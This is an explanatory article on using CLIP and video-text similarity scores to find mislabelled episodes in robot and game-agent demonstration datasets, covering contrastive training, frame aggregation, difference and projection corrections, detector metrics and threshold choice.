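# Using image-text and video-text similarity scores to detect mislabelled agent episodes

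## What is a mislabelled episode, and how can a similarity score reveal one?

Robots and game-playing agents often learn by imitation. Engineers record a person or another agent doing a task, store the recording with a sentence about it, and train a policy (the program that picks the agent's next action) to reproduce the recorded behaviour when given that sentence. An *episode* is one recorded attempt, which here means mainly its sequence of camera or screen frames, and its *description* is the sentence stored with it. Some descriptions are instructions given before the attempt, such as "put the red mug in the sink", while others are accounts that a person or a model wrote afterwards. An episode is *mislabelled* if its description does not match what the agent did.

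A person could find most such errors by watching every recording, but this would take a long time because robot collections now hold tens of thousands of episodes. Models such as CLIP allow a faster check by converting images and sentences into vectors in a shared space, where matching images and sentences should lie close together. An episode that lies far from its own description may be mislabelled and should be reviewed.

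### Why a wrong description does damage

During training, the policy learns what an instruction means from the behaviour paired with it. Suppose the arm takes a mug out of the sink, but the stored sentence reads "put the red mug in the sink". Training then pushes the policy towards removing mugs when somebody asks it to put them in. The motion may be smooth and purposeful, so a filter that looks for clumsy or failed attempts will miss the error. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, call this an instruction–trajectory mismatch and measure the harm it causes.

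Holk and colleagues corrupted 30% of the instructions in LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, and trained policies with and without the episodes that their auditing method flagged. Removing the flagged episodes raised the success rate on the LIBERO-Goal tasks from 58.7% to 77.5%. It made no real difference on LIBERO-10 (51.0% against 51.2%), and on LIBERO-Object the unfiltered policy did slightly better, though within the spread between training runs. Holk and colleagues suspect that in some of these tasks the layout of the scene reveals the task, so a policy can succeed while ignoring the instruction. To test this, they kept the LIBERO-Object scenes but changed the instruction to name a different object. Filtering then raised the success rate from 15.0% to 30.9%, and the share of trials in which the policy grasped the object suggested by the familiar scene instead of the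 one named in the instruction fell from 40.3% to 14.3%. Mislabelled episodes can therefore harm a policy without lowering its ordinary success rate.

### Kinds of wrong description

A kitchen arm with a red mug, a blue bowl and a sink is enough to illustrate the main kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Stored description | What the arm did |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Put the red mug in the sink" | Put the red mug in the sink |
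| Wrong object | "Put the red mug in the sink" | Put the blue bowl in the sink |
| Wrong action | "Put the red mug in the sink" | Took the red mug out of the sink |
| Failure described as success | "Put the red mug in the sink" | Lifted the red mug and dropped it on the counter |
| Incomplete description | "Put the red mug in the sink" | Put the red mug in the sink, then turned on the tap |
| Meaningless description | "Test run" | Put the red mug in the sink |

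Holk and colleagues study two kinds of mismatch, wrong objects and wrong actions. Their examples include a "pick" labelled as a "place" and the closing of an oven labelled as its opening. In a failed attempt, by contrast, the label correctly describes the task the robot attempted. *I-FailSense* (2025), a study of failure detection in robots, makes the same distinction. It classes a robot rotating the correct cube to the right when instructed to rotate it left as "semantic misalignment", and a knife slipping through the gripper as a control failure. The distinction matters for detection because a failed attempt may look like a success in all but the last few frames.

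Whether an incomplete description counts as an error is a judgement call. If an arm puts a red mug in the sink and then turns on the tap, the description "Put the red mug in the sink" is true, but a policy trained on many such episodes may learn to turn on the tap without being told to. Auditors need to agree on whether these descriptions are errors, or they will report different noise rates (shares of mislabelled episodes) for the same data. Meaningless descriptions such as "Test run" are easier to classify because no frame could confirm or refute them, and a plain text search will find many of them without a vision model.

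Machine-written descriptions can also be wrong. *Physical Words* (2026), a project on robot manipulation, used a GPT model to divide demonstrations into short actions and name each one. The model's labels agreed with human labels on 95% of 500 samples. Most of the errors were subtle misidentifications of the action. For example, the model could label a finger tapping on the table during a pause as a "click", although no button was pressed.

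### What is wrong with the labels in robot datasets

*MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of such flaws. It describes MolmoAct2, an open robot-control model from a team led by the Allen Institute for AI. The training data came partly from recordings that hobbyists and small laboratories had uploaded for the SO-100 and SO-101, two cheap robot arms, and the task descriptions included "lerobot_test" and "Test run". *SmolVLA* (2025) had already reported similar problems in a selection of 481 community datasets with about 22,900 episodes. Some instructions were placeholders such as "task desc", others were commands as vague as "Hold" or "Up", and some datasets had no instructions.

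Fang and colleagues also object to repetition. BC-Z, an academic robot dataset, has 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 episodes, a ratio of 0.26%. On average, about 380 episodes share each instruction, and the instruction may be true of every one of them, so the low ratio is not a measure of error. The team's own two-armed dataset, collected under strict protocols, initially had only 34 distinct instructions for about 34,500 demonstrations. Repetition is a flaw for training because it exposes the policy to few ways of phrasing a request. It is convenient for finding errors, though, because a detector can compare the stored instruction's score with the scores of the other instructions on a short, fixed list.

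Datasets also contain failed attempts. Fang and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of episodes in DROID, a large collection of recordings from one type of robot arm in many locations, contain idle stretches, failures or repetitive instructions. They kept only episodes marked as successful and cut out the idle parts. For the community data, they averaged TOPReward, an automatic quality score, over three sampled episodes per dataset and dropped 438 of 1,660 datasets. Because this filter measured the general quality of whole datasets and did not check individual descriptions, the 26% of datasets dropped is not an estimate of how many episodes are mislabelled.

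The team then rewrote the instructions. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open vision-language model, twelve evenly spaced frames from each working camera along with the original instruction, and asked for a new instruction of a randomly chosen length. The number of distinct instructions across all their robot data rose from 71,121 to 146,485, or from 22% to 46% of the total. This again measures variety, and a distinct instruction can still be wrong. Because the prompt states the old instruction as the task, the model could carry its errors into the new one. None of these figures is a noise rate, which would require comparing a random sample of descriptions with the recordings.

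### From contrastive training to a similarity score

CLIP, the best-known model for comparing pictures with sentences, came from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. It consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a projection that produces a vector of the same length, the *embedding*, so that one can compare an image with a sentence directly. The comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image embedding $v$ and a text embedding $t$,

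$$s(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by both vectors' lengths gives a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on their directions. If both vectors have length 1, the dot product and the cosine are equal.

At the start of training these cosines mean nothing. Training gives them a meaning by setting the two encoders a matching problem over and over:

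1. Take a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ texts, and compute all the embeddings.
2. Compute the cosine of every image with every text. This fills an $N\times N$ matrix in which the entry $s_{ij}$ compares image $i$ with text $j$. The $N$ true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other $N^2-N$ entries are mismatches.
3. Adjust both encoders so that the diagonal entries rise and the rest fall.

For CLIP, $N$ was 32,768, so each image had to pick out its own text from among 32,767 wrong ones.

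The quantity that training reduces in the last step is the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for a more general problem: given some context, find the one sample that belongs to it among $N$ candidates. Their version had no temperature. The form with cosine similarity and a temperature $\tau$, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives as the standard definition, becomes for images and texts

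$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text for image $i$, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1. Radford and colleagues also compute the loss in the other direction, using the probability of the correct image for each text, and average the two losses.

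The temperature $\tau$ determines how much a small difference in cosine changes the probability of a match. In an invented batch of three image-text pairs, an image of the mug in the sink has cosine 0.30 with its own text and 0.22 and 0.18 with the others. At $\tau=0.07$, the value at which CLIP's training began, the correct text gets a probability of 67%. At $\tau=0.01$, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, the same cosines give it more than 99.9%. A trained model can therefore assign a match a probability near 100% even when the raw similarity scores are close together, and a cosine of 0.30 is hard to interpret without knowing how other sentences score on the same image.

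The mathematics also shows what the score measures. Van den Oord and colleagues prove that the best possible scoring function for their loss is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)},$$

that is, to how much more probable the sample $x$ is in the context $c$ than it is in general. With an image for $x$ and a sentence for $c$, this is a measure of association. A picture of a red mug standing *beside* a sink is far more probable than the average internet picture under the text "a red mug in a sink", so it should score well there, even though the sentence is false of it. The score rests on a statistical link with truth, and the link will be weaker for some errors than for others.

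You can check an episode by embedding its frames and its description, computing the cosine similarity between the embeddings, and flagging the episode if the similarity falls below a threshold. CLIP takes single images, but other contrastive models replace the image encoder with a video encoder and train on videos paired with text.

### Reward, success test or label check

Much of the evidence on these scores comes from studies that used them for purposes other than finding wrong labels. Some used the cosine as a *reward*, the number a learning agent receives as feedback on how well it is doing. A reward is most useful if it rises as the mug approaches the sink. Others used it as a *success test*, to judge once, at the end, whether the agent carried out the instruction. A *label check* is used to judge whether the stored sentence correctly describes the recording. The calculation can be identical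 in all three uses, but what counts as a correct score depends on the use.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) clearly defines a success test, although its system is a vision-language judge (a generative model that answers whether the task succeeded) and not a contrastive model. The agent must complete the instruction by the end of the attempt. A dropped object, a wrong placement, an unfinished attempt and a different task all count as failures. A label check should give the same results as this test if the stored description is an instruction and every episode in the dataset is supposed to be a success. The results can differ when the description is an account of what happened. For example, "The arm drops the red mug beside the sink" may accurately describe a failed attempt at "put the red mug in the sink", in which case a label check must accept the episode even though a success test must reject it.

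Shortening a recording can also change which instruction it matches. The first half of a recording of a successful attempt does not show the mug reaching the sink, but it is a good example of "pick up the red mug". Chen used shortened episodes as artificial failures in training and warned that some of them might fulfil a shorter instruction.

A study's negative examples therefore determine whether it tests label checking or success detection. *I-FailSense* pairs DROID recordings with randomly mismatched instructions, so the behaviour is coherent but the instruction is wrong, which is close to a test of label checking. A test set of slipping knives and missed grasps measures success detection. Random mismatches are probably easier to detect than real labelling errors, because another episode's instruction will often differ in both object and action, while a real annotator may get only one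 word wrong.

Some episodes have no clear answer under either test. One person judged 200 community robot videos for Chen's evaluation and found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. A model will still assign each of those videos a similarity score.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a kitchen dataset has 1,000 episodes, of which 100 are mislabelled, a noise rate of 10%. A detector flags 120 episodes, with these (invented) results:

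| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 60 | 40 |
| Correct | 60 | 840 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged episodes that really are mislabelled, here 60 of 120, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of mislabelled episodes that the detector flagged, 60 of 100, or 60%. *F1* is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

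which comes to 0.55 and stays low if either of the two is low. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The detector is right about 900 episodes out of 1,000, and so is a detector that never flags anything.

All of these numbers are calculated at a single threshold. Raising the threshold makes the detector flag more episodes, which can only increase recall but usually reduces precision. *AUROC* and *AUPRC* summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled episode as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the noise rate, so a score of 0.3 is no better than guessing in a dataset where 30% of episodes are mislabelled, but much better than guessing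 where 1% are.

The noise rate affects precision just as strongly, though it doesn't change the AUROC. The detector above catches 60% of the mislabelled episodes and wrongly flags one correct episode in fifteen. If those rates stay fixed and 30% of the dataset is mislabelled, the rate that Holk and colleagues injected for their audit, precision rises to 79%. If only 1% is mislabelled, precision drops to 8%, and a reviewer would see about eleven correct episodes for each mislabelled one flagged.

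Comparisons between studies also depend on which class each study treats as positive. A label audit treats mislabelled episodes as positive, whereas success detectors usually treat successes as positive. Reversing both the classes and the ranking leaves AUROC unchanged but changes the other measures. For example, the detector in the table has an F1 of 0.94 when correctly labelled episodes are the positive class.

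## How is a whole episode reduced to one score?

CLIP takes one image at a time, while an episode may contain hundreds of frames. To compare an episode with its description, you have to pick one frame or combine several into one embedding. *A Straightforward Framework For Video Retrieval Using CLIP* (2021) treats this as finding an aggregation function that turns the embeddings of the sampled frames into a single vector with as many entries as the text embedding. The score can't reflect any information this function discards, so if two recordings end up with the same embedding, no threshold can separate them.

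### One frame or two

Scoring only the last frame takes the least compute, and it can be enough when the description names a visible end state. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP's cosine similarity between a single frame and the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" as a reward, and a simulated humanoid learned to kneel. Descriptions of changes are harder to check from the last frame. If an arm moves a red mug from a sink to a counter, the last frame shows a mug on a counter, as it would if the mug had been there all along.

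Adding the first frame makes it possible to compare before and after. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, join the embeddings of the first and last frames end to end and pass them through a small trained network, which outputs one embedding for the episode. R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of people, replaces cosine similarity with a network that takes the first frame, the current frame and the sentence together and outputs a score directly, as Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*. The network is trained so that the score rises as a video proceeds and is higher for correct pairs of video and sentence than for incorrect ones.

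The first and last frames still leave out everything in between. If the arm stirs a pot, or turns a tap on and then off, the two frames may be almost identical.

### Averaging the frames

The simplest way to use more frames is to average their embeddings. *CLIP4Clip* (2021), a study of video search with CLIP, calls the result an "average frame":

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}v_i.$$

This adds nothing to CLIP that needs training, and it is easy to interpret, because the dot product with a text embedding $t$ is the average of the separate dot products:

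$$\bar v\cdot t=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}v_i\cdot t.$$

If the text and frame embeddings all have length 1, the dot product of the text embedding with the average frame embedding equals the average of the individual frame scores. The cosine differs slightly because it also divides by the length of the average embedding, which is less than 1 unless all the frames have the same embedding. For example, if two frames have cosines of 0.20 and 0.30 with the text and 0.80 with each other, their average has length 0.95, so its cosine with the text is 0.26 instead of 0.25. Episodes with more visual change get a slightly larger boost, even if the change is unrelated to the description.

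A bigger problem is that averaging dilutes the few frames that show the outcome. Suppose the mug is in the sink for only the last 10 of 100 frames. If those frames score 0.30 against the description and the other 90 score 0.22, the average is 0.228. A failed attempt that scores 0.22 throughout is 0.08 lower at the last frame but only 0.008 lower on average.

The average also ignores the order of the frames. A video of an arm taking a mug out of a sink has roughly the same frames as a video of an arm putting it in, but in reverse order, so their averages are roughly the same. *An Empirical Study of Excitation and Aggregation Design Adaptions in CLIP4Clip* (2024) describes averaging as effective in general but harmful for tasks that depend heavily on time.

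### Learned temporal layers

A trained layer can account for the order of the frames when combining them. *CLIP4Clip* tests two approaches. In the first, a sequence model adjusts each frame's embedding according to the others, and the adjusted embeddings are then averaged. In the second, a transformer processes the frames and the caption together, and a final layer outputs their similarity.

The joint network can relate individual words to individual frames, but it would need much more compute in a label check that also scores each episode against alternative descriptions. Testing 10,000 episodes against 100 sentences would take a million runs of the joint network, whereas separate embeddings need 10,100 encodings and a million dot products, which take little compute.

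MineCLIP keeps the embeddings separate. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, trained it on 640,000 short clips of the game Minecraft with the words spoken over them. It scores a window of 16 consecutive frames as follows:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns each frame, resized to 160 by 256 pixels, into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. An aggregator combines the 16 vectors into one.
3. Two small extra layers refine the result.
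4. The model compares this video embedding with the embedding of the sentence, which comes from CLIP's text encoder.

Fan and colleagues trained the new parts and only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder. They built two versions of the aggregator, one of which averages the 16 vectors. The other is a two-layer transformer, which uses attention (learned weights that determine how much each frame affects the others) and so can pick up the order of events.

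The attention version was usually the better reward. Agents trained with it milked a cow in 64.5% of test episodes and hunted one in 83.5%, against 6.5% and 0% with averaging. But averaging did better at fighting zombies, with 72.3% against 47.3%. Some of these success rates varied widely between training runs, and none of them measures how accurately the score judges a recording. When Fan and colleagues used both versions as success tests on four other tasks, averaging agreed with human judges about as well as attention did. Those tasks included finding an ocean and digging a hole, whose results are visible in individual frames, so the order of frames may have mattered little.

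An episode longer than 16 frames produces a new score each time the window moves, so an auditor needs a rule for combining the scores. Taking the highest score is lenient, because the episode passes if a single window resembles the description. Averaging the scores brings back dilution, and using only the last window can miss an action that happened early. Scoring every window is practical because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 frames, and Fan and colleagues store the frame embeddings so that only the aggregator has to run again.

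MineCLIP's aggregator receives one vector per frame, so it cannot recover small movements that the image encoder failed to record. In *Policy Adaptation from Foundation Model Feedback*, Ge, Macaluso and colleagues (2022) combine the frames earlier. They argue that CLIP cannot label recorded demonstrations directly because it learned from single images with captions about static content. To recognise "push the sliding door to the left side", a model has to compare positions across frames. They therefore insert 3D convolutions, filters that span neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels, between the layers of CLIP's image encoder, and train only these filters.

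### RoboCLIP: one score for a whole episode

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, used a model designed for video from the start. S3D had learned from HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text. The clips show a variety of people, rooms and camera angles, but no robots handling objects. Sontakke and colleagues hoped that this variety would make the embeddings depend on the activity and not on who performs it, and they used S3D without fine-tuning. Their method gives each episode exactly one score:

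1. Save the episode as 128 frames.
2. Reduce these to 32 frames, the number S3D was built to take.
3. Crop each frame around its centre to 250 by 250 pixels, to match the preparation of S3D's training videos.
4. Encode the 32 frames together as a video vector $z^v$, and the sentence as a text vector $z^d$.
5. Compute the dot product $z^d\cdot z^v$ without any scaling, and give it to the agent as its reward at the last step. The reward at every earlier step is zero.

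The second and third steps can lose the event that the description mentions. If the 32 frames are evenly spaced, the method keeps one frame in four, and a three-frame button press can fall between two sampled frames. In a recording of 1,280 frames, the samples would be 40 frames apart. The crop removes anything near the edge of the picture, such as a mug the arm sets down at the far end of the counter. An auditor should look at the sampled and cropped video before concluding from a low score that the description is wrong.

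#### Why the unscaled product is a problem

The unscaled product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so a longer vector can score higher without pointing closer to the text. Suppose the text vector has length 1. Episode A has a video vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.30 with the text, so it scores 3.0. Episode B has a video vector of length 14 and a cosine of 0.25, so it scores 3.5, higher than A even though its direction is further from the text's.

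Vector length matters less in RoboCLIP than it would in a label check. RoboCLIP scores an agent learning one task against one sentence, so the length of the text vector multiplies every reward by the same constant, and only the length of the video vector varies. A dataset contains many sentences, so scores compared against a single threshold would vary with the lengths of both vectors. Ranking several descriptions of the same episode removes the effect of the video vector's length, but not the effect of the text vectors' lengths.

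Using the cosine avoids the problem. But if a model was trained with unnormalized dot products, the vector lengths may carry some information about the match. Both the cosine and the dot product are worth trying on a sample of episodes that people have checked.

### What RoboCLIP's experiments measured

Before training any agents, Sontakke and colleagues checked whether S3D's scores were meaningful for robot videos. They collected 10 videos per task from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The videos varied in true reward, the simulator's measure of how well the arm is doing. For each combination of task and text, they computed the correlation between the true reward and the RoboCLIP score. The correct text gave the highest correlation for every task. The texts included "robot opening green drawer" and "robot closing green drawer", so the check covered opposite actions as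 well as different objects.

This is the part of the study closest to a label check, but correlation is the wrong measure for one. It shows whether the score rises and falls with progress, but ignores how high the score is overall. A label check needs the right text to score higher than a wrong one, yet a wrong text could score higher on every video and still have the lower correlation. The matrix's caption does describe a comparison of scores, with text-video similarities higher on the diagonal, but this conflicts with the explanation in the main text. Sontakke and colleagues give no values under either reading. Ten videos are also very few, since a correlation of 0.5 measured on ten points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

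#### Training with a sentence

Sontakke and colleagues then trained agents on three Meta-World tasks, using one sentence for each. Before any training on the true reward, these agents earned more than twice as much true reward as agents trained with two imitation methods that received a single demonstration. The comparison somewhat favours RoboCLIP, because its procedure keeps the version of a policy that earns the most true reward, which would not be available on a real robot.

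The sentence for the door-closing task was "robot closing black box", which seems to describe how the door looks in the simulator. Someone choosing a reward can pick wording that suits the model, but an auditor has to score the stored description as it is, which may well be "close the door".

In harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, the policies sometimes approached the right object without finishing the job. Further training on one full demonstration turned these partial successes into complete ones and improved the rewards by about 200%. S3D may give almost the same score to an arm that reaches a tap as to one that turns it, or the score may have been fine and the agents never found the full movement while exploring. The first explanation would be a problem for label checking, because a failure described as a success would keep a high score. Scoring finished and unfinished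 attempts against the same sentence would test this without training an agent.

#### Replacing the video encoder with CLIP

Sontakke and colleagues also tried replacing S3D with CLIP, comparing the last frame of each episode with a sentence. They report that this gave no useful training signal, and they suspect that a single image lacks information about movement and completion.

CLIP and S3D differ in architecture and training data as well as in the number of frames they take, and the S3D agents in the comparison learned from a video demonstration instead of a sentence. Sontakke and colleagues also describe their CLIP as trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by category, whereas Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on images and texts from the internet.

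Even a clean result would not rule out using the last frame to check labels. A score that stays flat until the mug lands in the sink is a poor reward, but it could distinguish finished episodes from unfinished ones very well.

#### Training with a video

The method can also compare an episode with a video instead of a sentence. In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen whose appearance suits S3D poorly, agents learned to move a kettle and open two cabinets, each from one recorded demonstration. They also copied the style of the demonstrations, including a wide swing of the arm and a twirl of the wrist, so S3D's embedding evidently contains a good deal of information about style. This is a nuisance when checking labels, because a direct movement and a twirling one may score differently even though "open the cabinet" describes both equally well.

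Videos from outside the simulator also worked. Sontakke and colleagues used animations of a hand pushing a button and opening a drawer, and a phone recording of a person opening a fridge. The resulting agents outperformed those trained with the imitation methods by a factor of two to three.

Using two or four demonstrations was worse than using one. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that combining several demonstrations amounts to comparing the episode with a blend of their vectors, which may not correspond to any successful attempt. Averaging the frames of an episode may have the same problem.

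Yet arithmetic on embeddings can work. Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a button-pushing video, subtracted the text embedding for the button and added the one for a drawer. An agent trained with the result closed a drawer better than one trained with a sentence alone.

#### Noise within an episode

Encoding more of the episode doesn't make the score steady. Adeniji and colleagues gave another video model, InternVideo, eight frames evenly spaced across the episode so far. They plotted its score throughout an expert episode in RLBench, a robot-arm simulator, alongside the scores from R3M and a corrected version of CLIP. All three scores were very noisy, and none rose smoothly as the expert completed the task. The score used for a label check may therefore depend on exactly when the recording stops. Trimming a few frames from the end and scoring the episode again would show how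 much.

### Subtracting the first frame and an opposite description

A CLIP score reflects everything in the picture, including the kitchen, the lighting and the arm itself, although these have no bearing on whether the arm moved the mug. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, proposed comparing *changes* instead. They subtract the embedding of the first frame from that of the current frame, and the embedding of a starting state from that of the goal. Adeniji and colleagues write the version for text as

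$$r_i=\bigl(F(s_i)-F(s_0)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(L(x)-L(x_0)\bigr).$$

$F$ is CLIP's image encoder and $L$ its text encoder. The first frame is $s_0$, and $s_i$ is the frame to score, which in a label check would normally be the last one. The description is $x$, and $x_0$ is a sentence for the opposite action, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave". Multiplying out the brackets makes the formula easier to read:

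$$r_i=\bigl[F(s_i)\cdot L(x)-F(s_0)\cdot L(x)\bigr]-\bigl[F(s_i)\cdot L(x_0)-F(s_0)\cdot L(x_0)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the description's score rose during the episode, and the second is the amount by which the opposite's score rose. Suppose that an arm puts a red mug in a sink and the four scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | "Put the red mug in the sink" | "Take the red mug out of the sink" |
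|---|---|---|
| First frame | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Last frame | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The description gained 0.04 and the opposite lost 0.01, so the difference score is 0.05. Playing the recording backwards swaps the rows and changes the score to −0.05, whereas the average of the frames would stay the same. If the arm moves nothing and returns to its starting position, the score is close to zero, even if the mug was in the sink the whole time. The correction is aimed at two of the errors that a last-frame score handles badly: reversed actions and actions that never took place.

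The subtraction removes whatever the first and last frames share, and whatever the two sentences share. Both sentences mention a red mug and a sink, so much of the information about which object the arm should move may cancel. Suppose the arm puts a blue bowl in the sink instead, and all four scores are 0.04 lower because neither frame contains a red mug. The difference score is still 0.05, but the plain score of the last frame drops from 0.30 to 0.26, which gives the auditor some warning.

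Cui and colleagues treat this cancellation as an advantage. They propose using pictures of a cabinet door being opened to specify "opening microwave", because both actions are forms of opening. This helps someone who has no pictures of the right microwave, but an auditor checking for wrong objects would want a cabinet and a microwave to score differently.

The method also has practical problems. Many descriptions, such as "wipe the counter", have no obvious opposite, and a poorly chosen one changes the score. If the camera moves, the first and last frames differ for reasons unrelated to the task. The formula uses an unscaled dot product, so a large change in the picture can produce a large score. Using the cosine instead would fix this, but when little has changed, dividing by a very short difference vector would magnify noise.

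The evidence for the correction comes from work on choosing goals and training agents. In a simulated kitchen with five tasks, Cui and colleagues tested how well different scores concentrated on the frames in which the goal had been reached. Difference scores did best for both image and text goals, although for text they worked best with straight-line distance rather than cosine. Adeniji and colleagues found that agents pretrained with the formula above later learned one task, picking up a cup, reasonably well. Neither group measured how many wrong descriptions the difference score catches.

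### Projecting onto the direction of the goal

Rocamonde and colleagues developed a correction that needs only one frame, which they call goal-baseline regularization. Besides the description of the goal, it takes a baseline sentence that describes the scene in its default state. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the frame, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1. Draw the line $L$ through $b$ and $g$, and let $\mathrm{proj}_L s$ be the point on it nearest to $s$. The score is

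$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\bigl\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L s+(1-\alpha)s-g\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha=0$ the projection disappears. Because $s$ and $g$ have length 1, $\lVert s-g\rVert^2=2-2\,s\cdot g$, and the score is simply the cosine $s\cdot g$.

To see what larger values do, write $p$ for the projected point. The step from $p$ to $s$ is at right angles to the line, so Pythagoras' theorem splits the formula into two penalties:

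$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\lVert p-g\rVert^2-\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\lVert s-p\rVert^2.$$

The first penalty grows as the frame gets further from the goal *along* the line between baseline and goal. The second grows with the frame's distance from that line, so it covers everything that doesn't help distinguish the two sentences. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ cuts the second penalty to a quarter, and $\alpha=1$ removes it.

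At full strength, then, only the frame's position along the line matters. If we call the baseline's position 0 and the goal's position 1, the frame's position is

$$\lambda=\frac12+\frac{s\cdot g-s\cdot b}{2(1-b\cdot g)}.$$

The frame enters this expression only through $s\cdot g-s\cdot b$, its cosine with the goal minus its cosine with the baseline. Full projection therefore scores the goal description relative to one alternative description. It also changes the scale of the score, so a threshold chosen for one value of $\alpha$ can't be reused for another. For example, if the frame has cosines of 0.30 with the goal and 0.27 with the baseline, and the goal and baseline have a cosine of 0.80 with each other, then $\lambda$ is 0.575 and the score is 0.96, compared with a plain cosine of 0.30.

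The projection can remove clutter such as the background, but its effect in a label check depends heavily on the baseline. The description "a red mug in a sink" and the baseline "a red mug and a sink" differ mainly in where the mug is, so if the object is actually a blue bowl, the projection may discard the evidence of that. With "a kitchen counter" as the baseline, the line from baseline to description also captures the presence of a mug and a sink, so less of that evidence should be lost. But a frame showing a red mug *beside* the sink would then also lie much of the way towards the goal. An auditor could run both baselines, since they are sensitive to different errors.

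Rocamonde and colleagues leave $\alpha$ adjustable because the direction from baseline to goal may not capture everything relevant. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. They tested the correction on MountainCar, a simple simulation in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. With realistic textures in the scene, stronger projection made the reward follow the slope of the hill more closely. On the kneeling task, the correction brought CLIP's rewards closer to human labels of individual frames, and it helped small models more than large ones. The humanoid also learned to kneel with the plain cosine, without the correction.

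The scene in these tests always contained the same car or the same robot, so losing information about the object's identity did no harm. Because the correction uses only one frame, a mug that was in the sink from the beginning scores as well as one that the arm put there.

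## Where should the threshold be set?

An auditor has to decide how low an episode's similarity score must be before the episode counts as suspect. This is hard because CLIP often gives true and false descriptions of a scene nearly the same score. Suppose an arm puts a red mug in a sink, and four descriptions get the cosines below. (The cosines are invented. The last two columns turn them into probabilities at two temperatures.)

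| Description | Cosine | Probability at $\tau=0.01$ | Probability at $\tau=0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the red mug in the sink" | 0.27 | 66% | 33% |
| "Take the red mug out of the sink" | 0.26 | 24% | 28% |
| "Put the blue bowl in the sink" | 0.25 | 9% | 25% |
| "Open the microwave" | 0.21 | 0.2% | 14% |

A cosine threshold of 0.24 accepts three of these four descriptions, two of which are false. A threshold of 0.265 accepts only the true one, but if dimmer lighting lowered all four cosines by 0.01, the auditor would flag a correct label.

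### Fixed cut-offs on the raw score

Fixed cut-offs are still common. *ReSpec* (2025), a study of filtering video for training, describes dropping pairs below a fixed CLIP cosine similarity as common practice in building large datasets. Koala, a video dataset, includes only clips whose best frame scores at least 0.26 with the text. A fixed cut-off suits people selecting web video, because the supply is nearly unlimited and they lose little by discarding good clips. In the example above, the same rule would accept "Take the red mug out of the sink".

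A threshold chosen for one model can be wrong for another, even if both are versions of CLIP. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) looked for the cosine similarity that best separates images containing an object from images without it. For each model, it fitted a logistic curve to the scores of 300,000 web images, labelled by an automatic object detector, and took the score at which the object was equally likely to be present or absent. This score was 0.215 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.147 for a version trained on LAION-2B, another web collection. A pair scoring 0.18 would therefore fall below the threshold for OpenAI's model but above it for the other.

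The boundary also depended on the amount of calibration data. For OpenAI's model, it was 0.234 with 20,000 images and 0.217 with 150,000. The smallest sample was imbalanced, which can shift the boundary by itself. When matches are rare, an image and text need a higher score before a match is as likely as a mismatch. The shift of 0.018 is larger than the gap between the scores for the true description of the mug and its opposite.

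The pictures affect the scores as much as the model does. *Bayesian Fields* (Maggio and Carlone, 2025) plots CLIP's cosine similarities for 32,000 matching and 992,000 mismatched pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Matches averaged 0.243 (standard deviation 0.035) and mismatches averaged 0.092 (standard deviation 0.039). Both sets of scores closely followed a bell curve. If matches and mismatches are equally common, the two curves cross at about 0.17, which would be a good threshold for captioned photographs.

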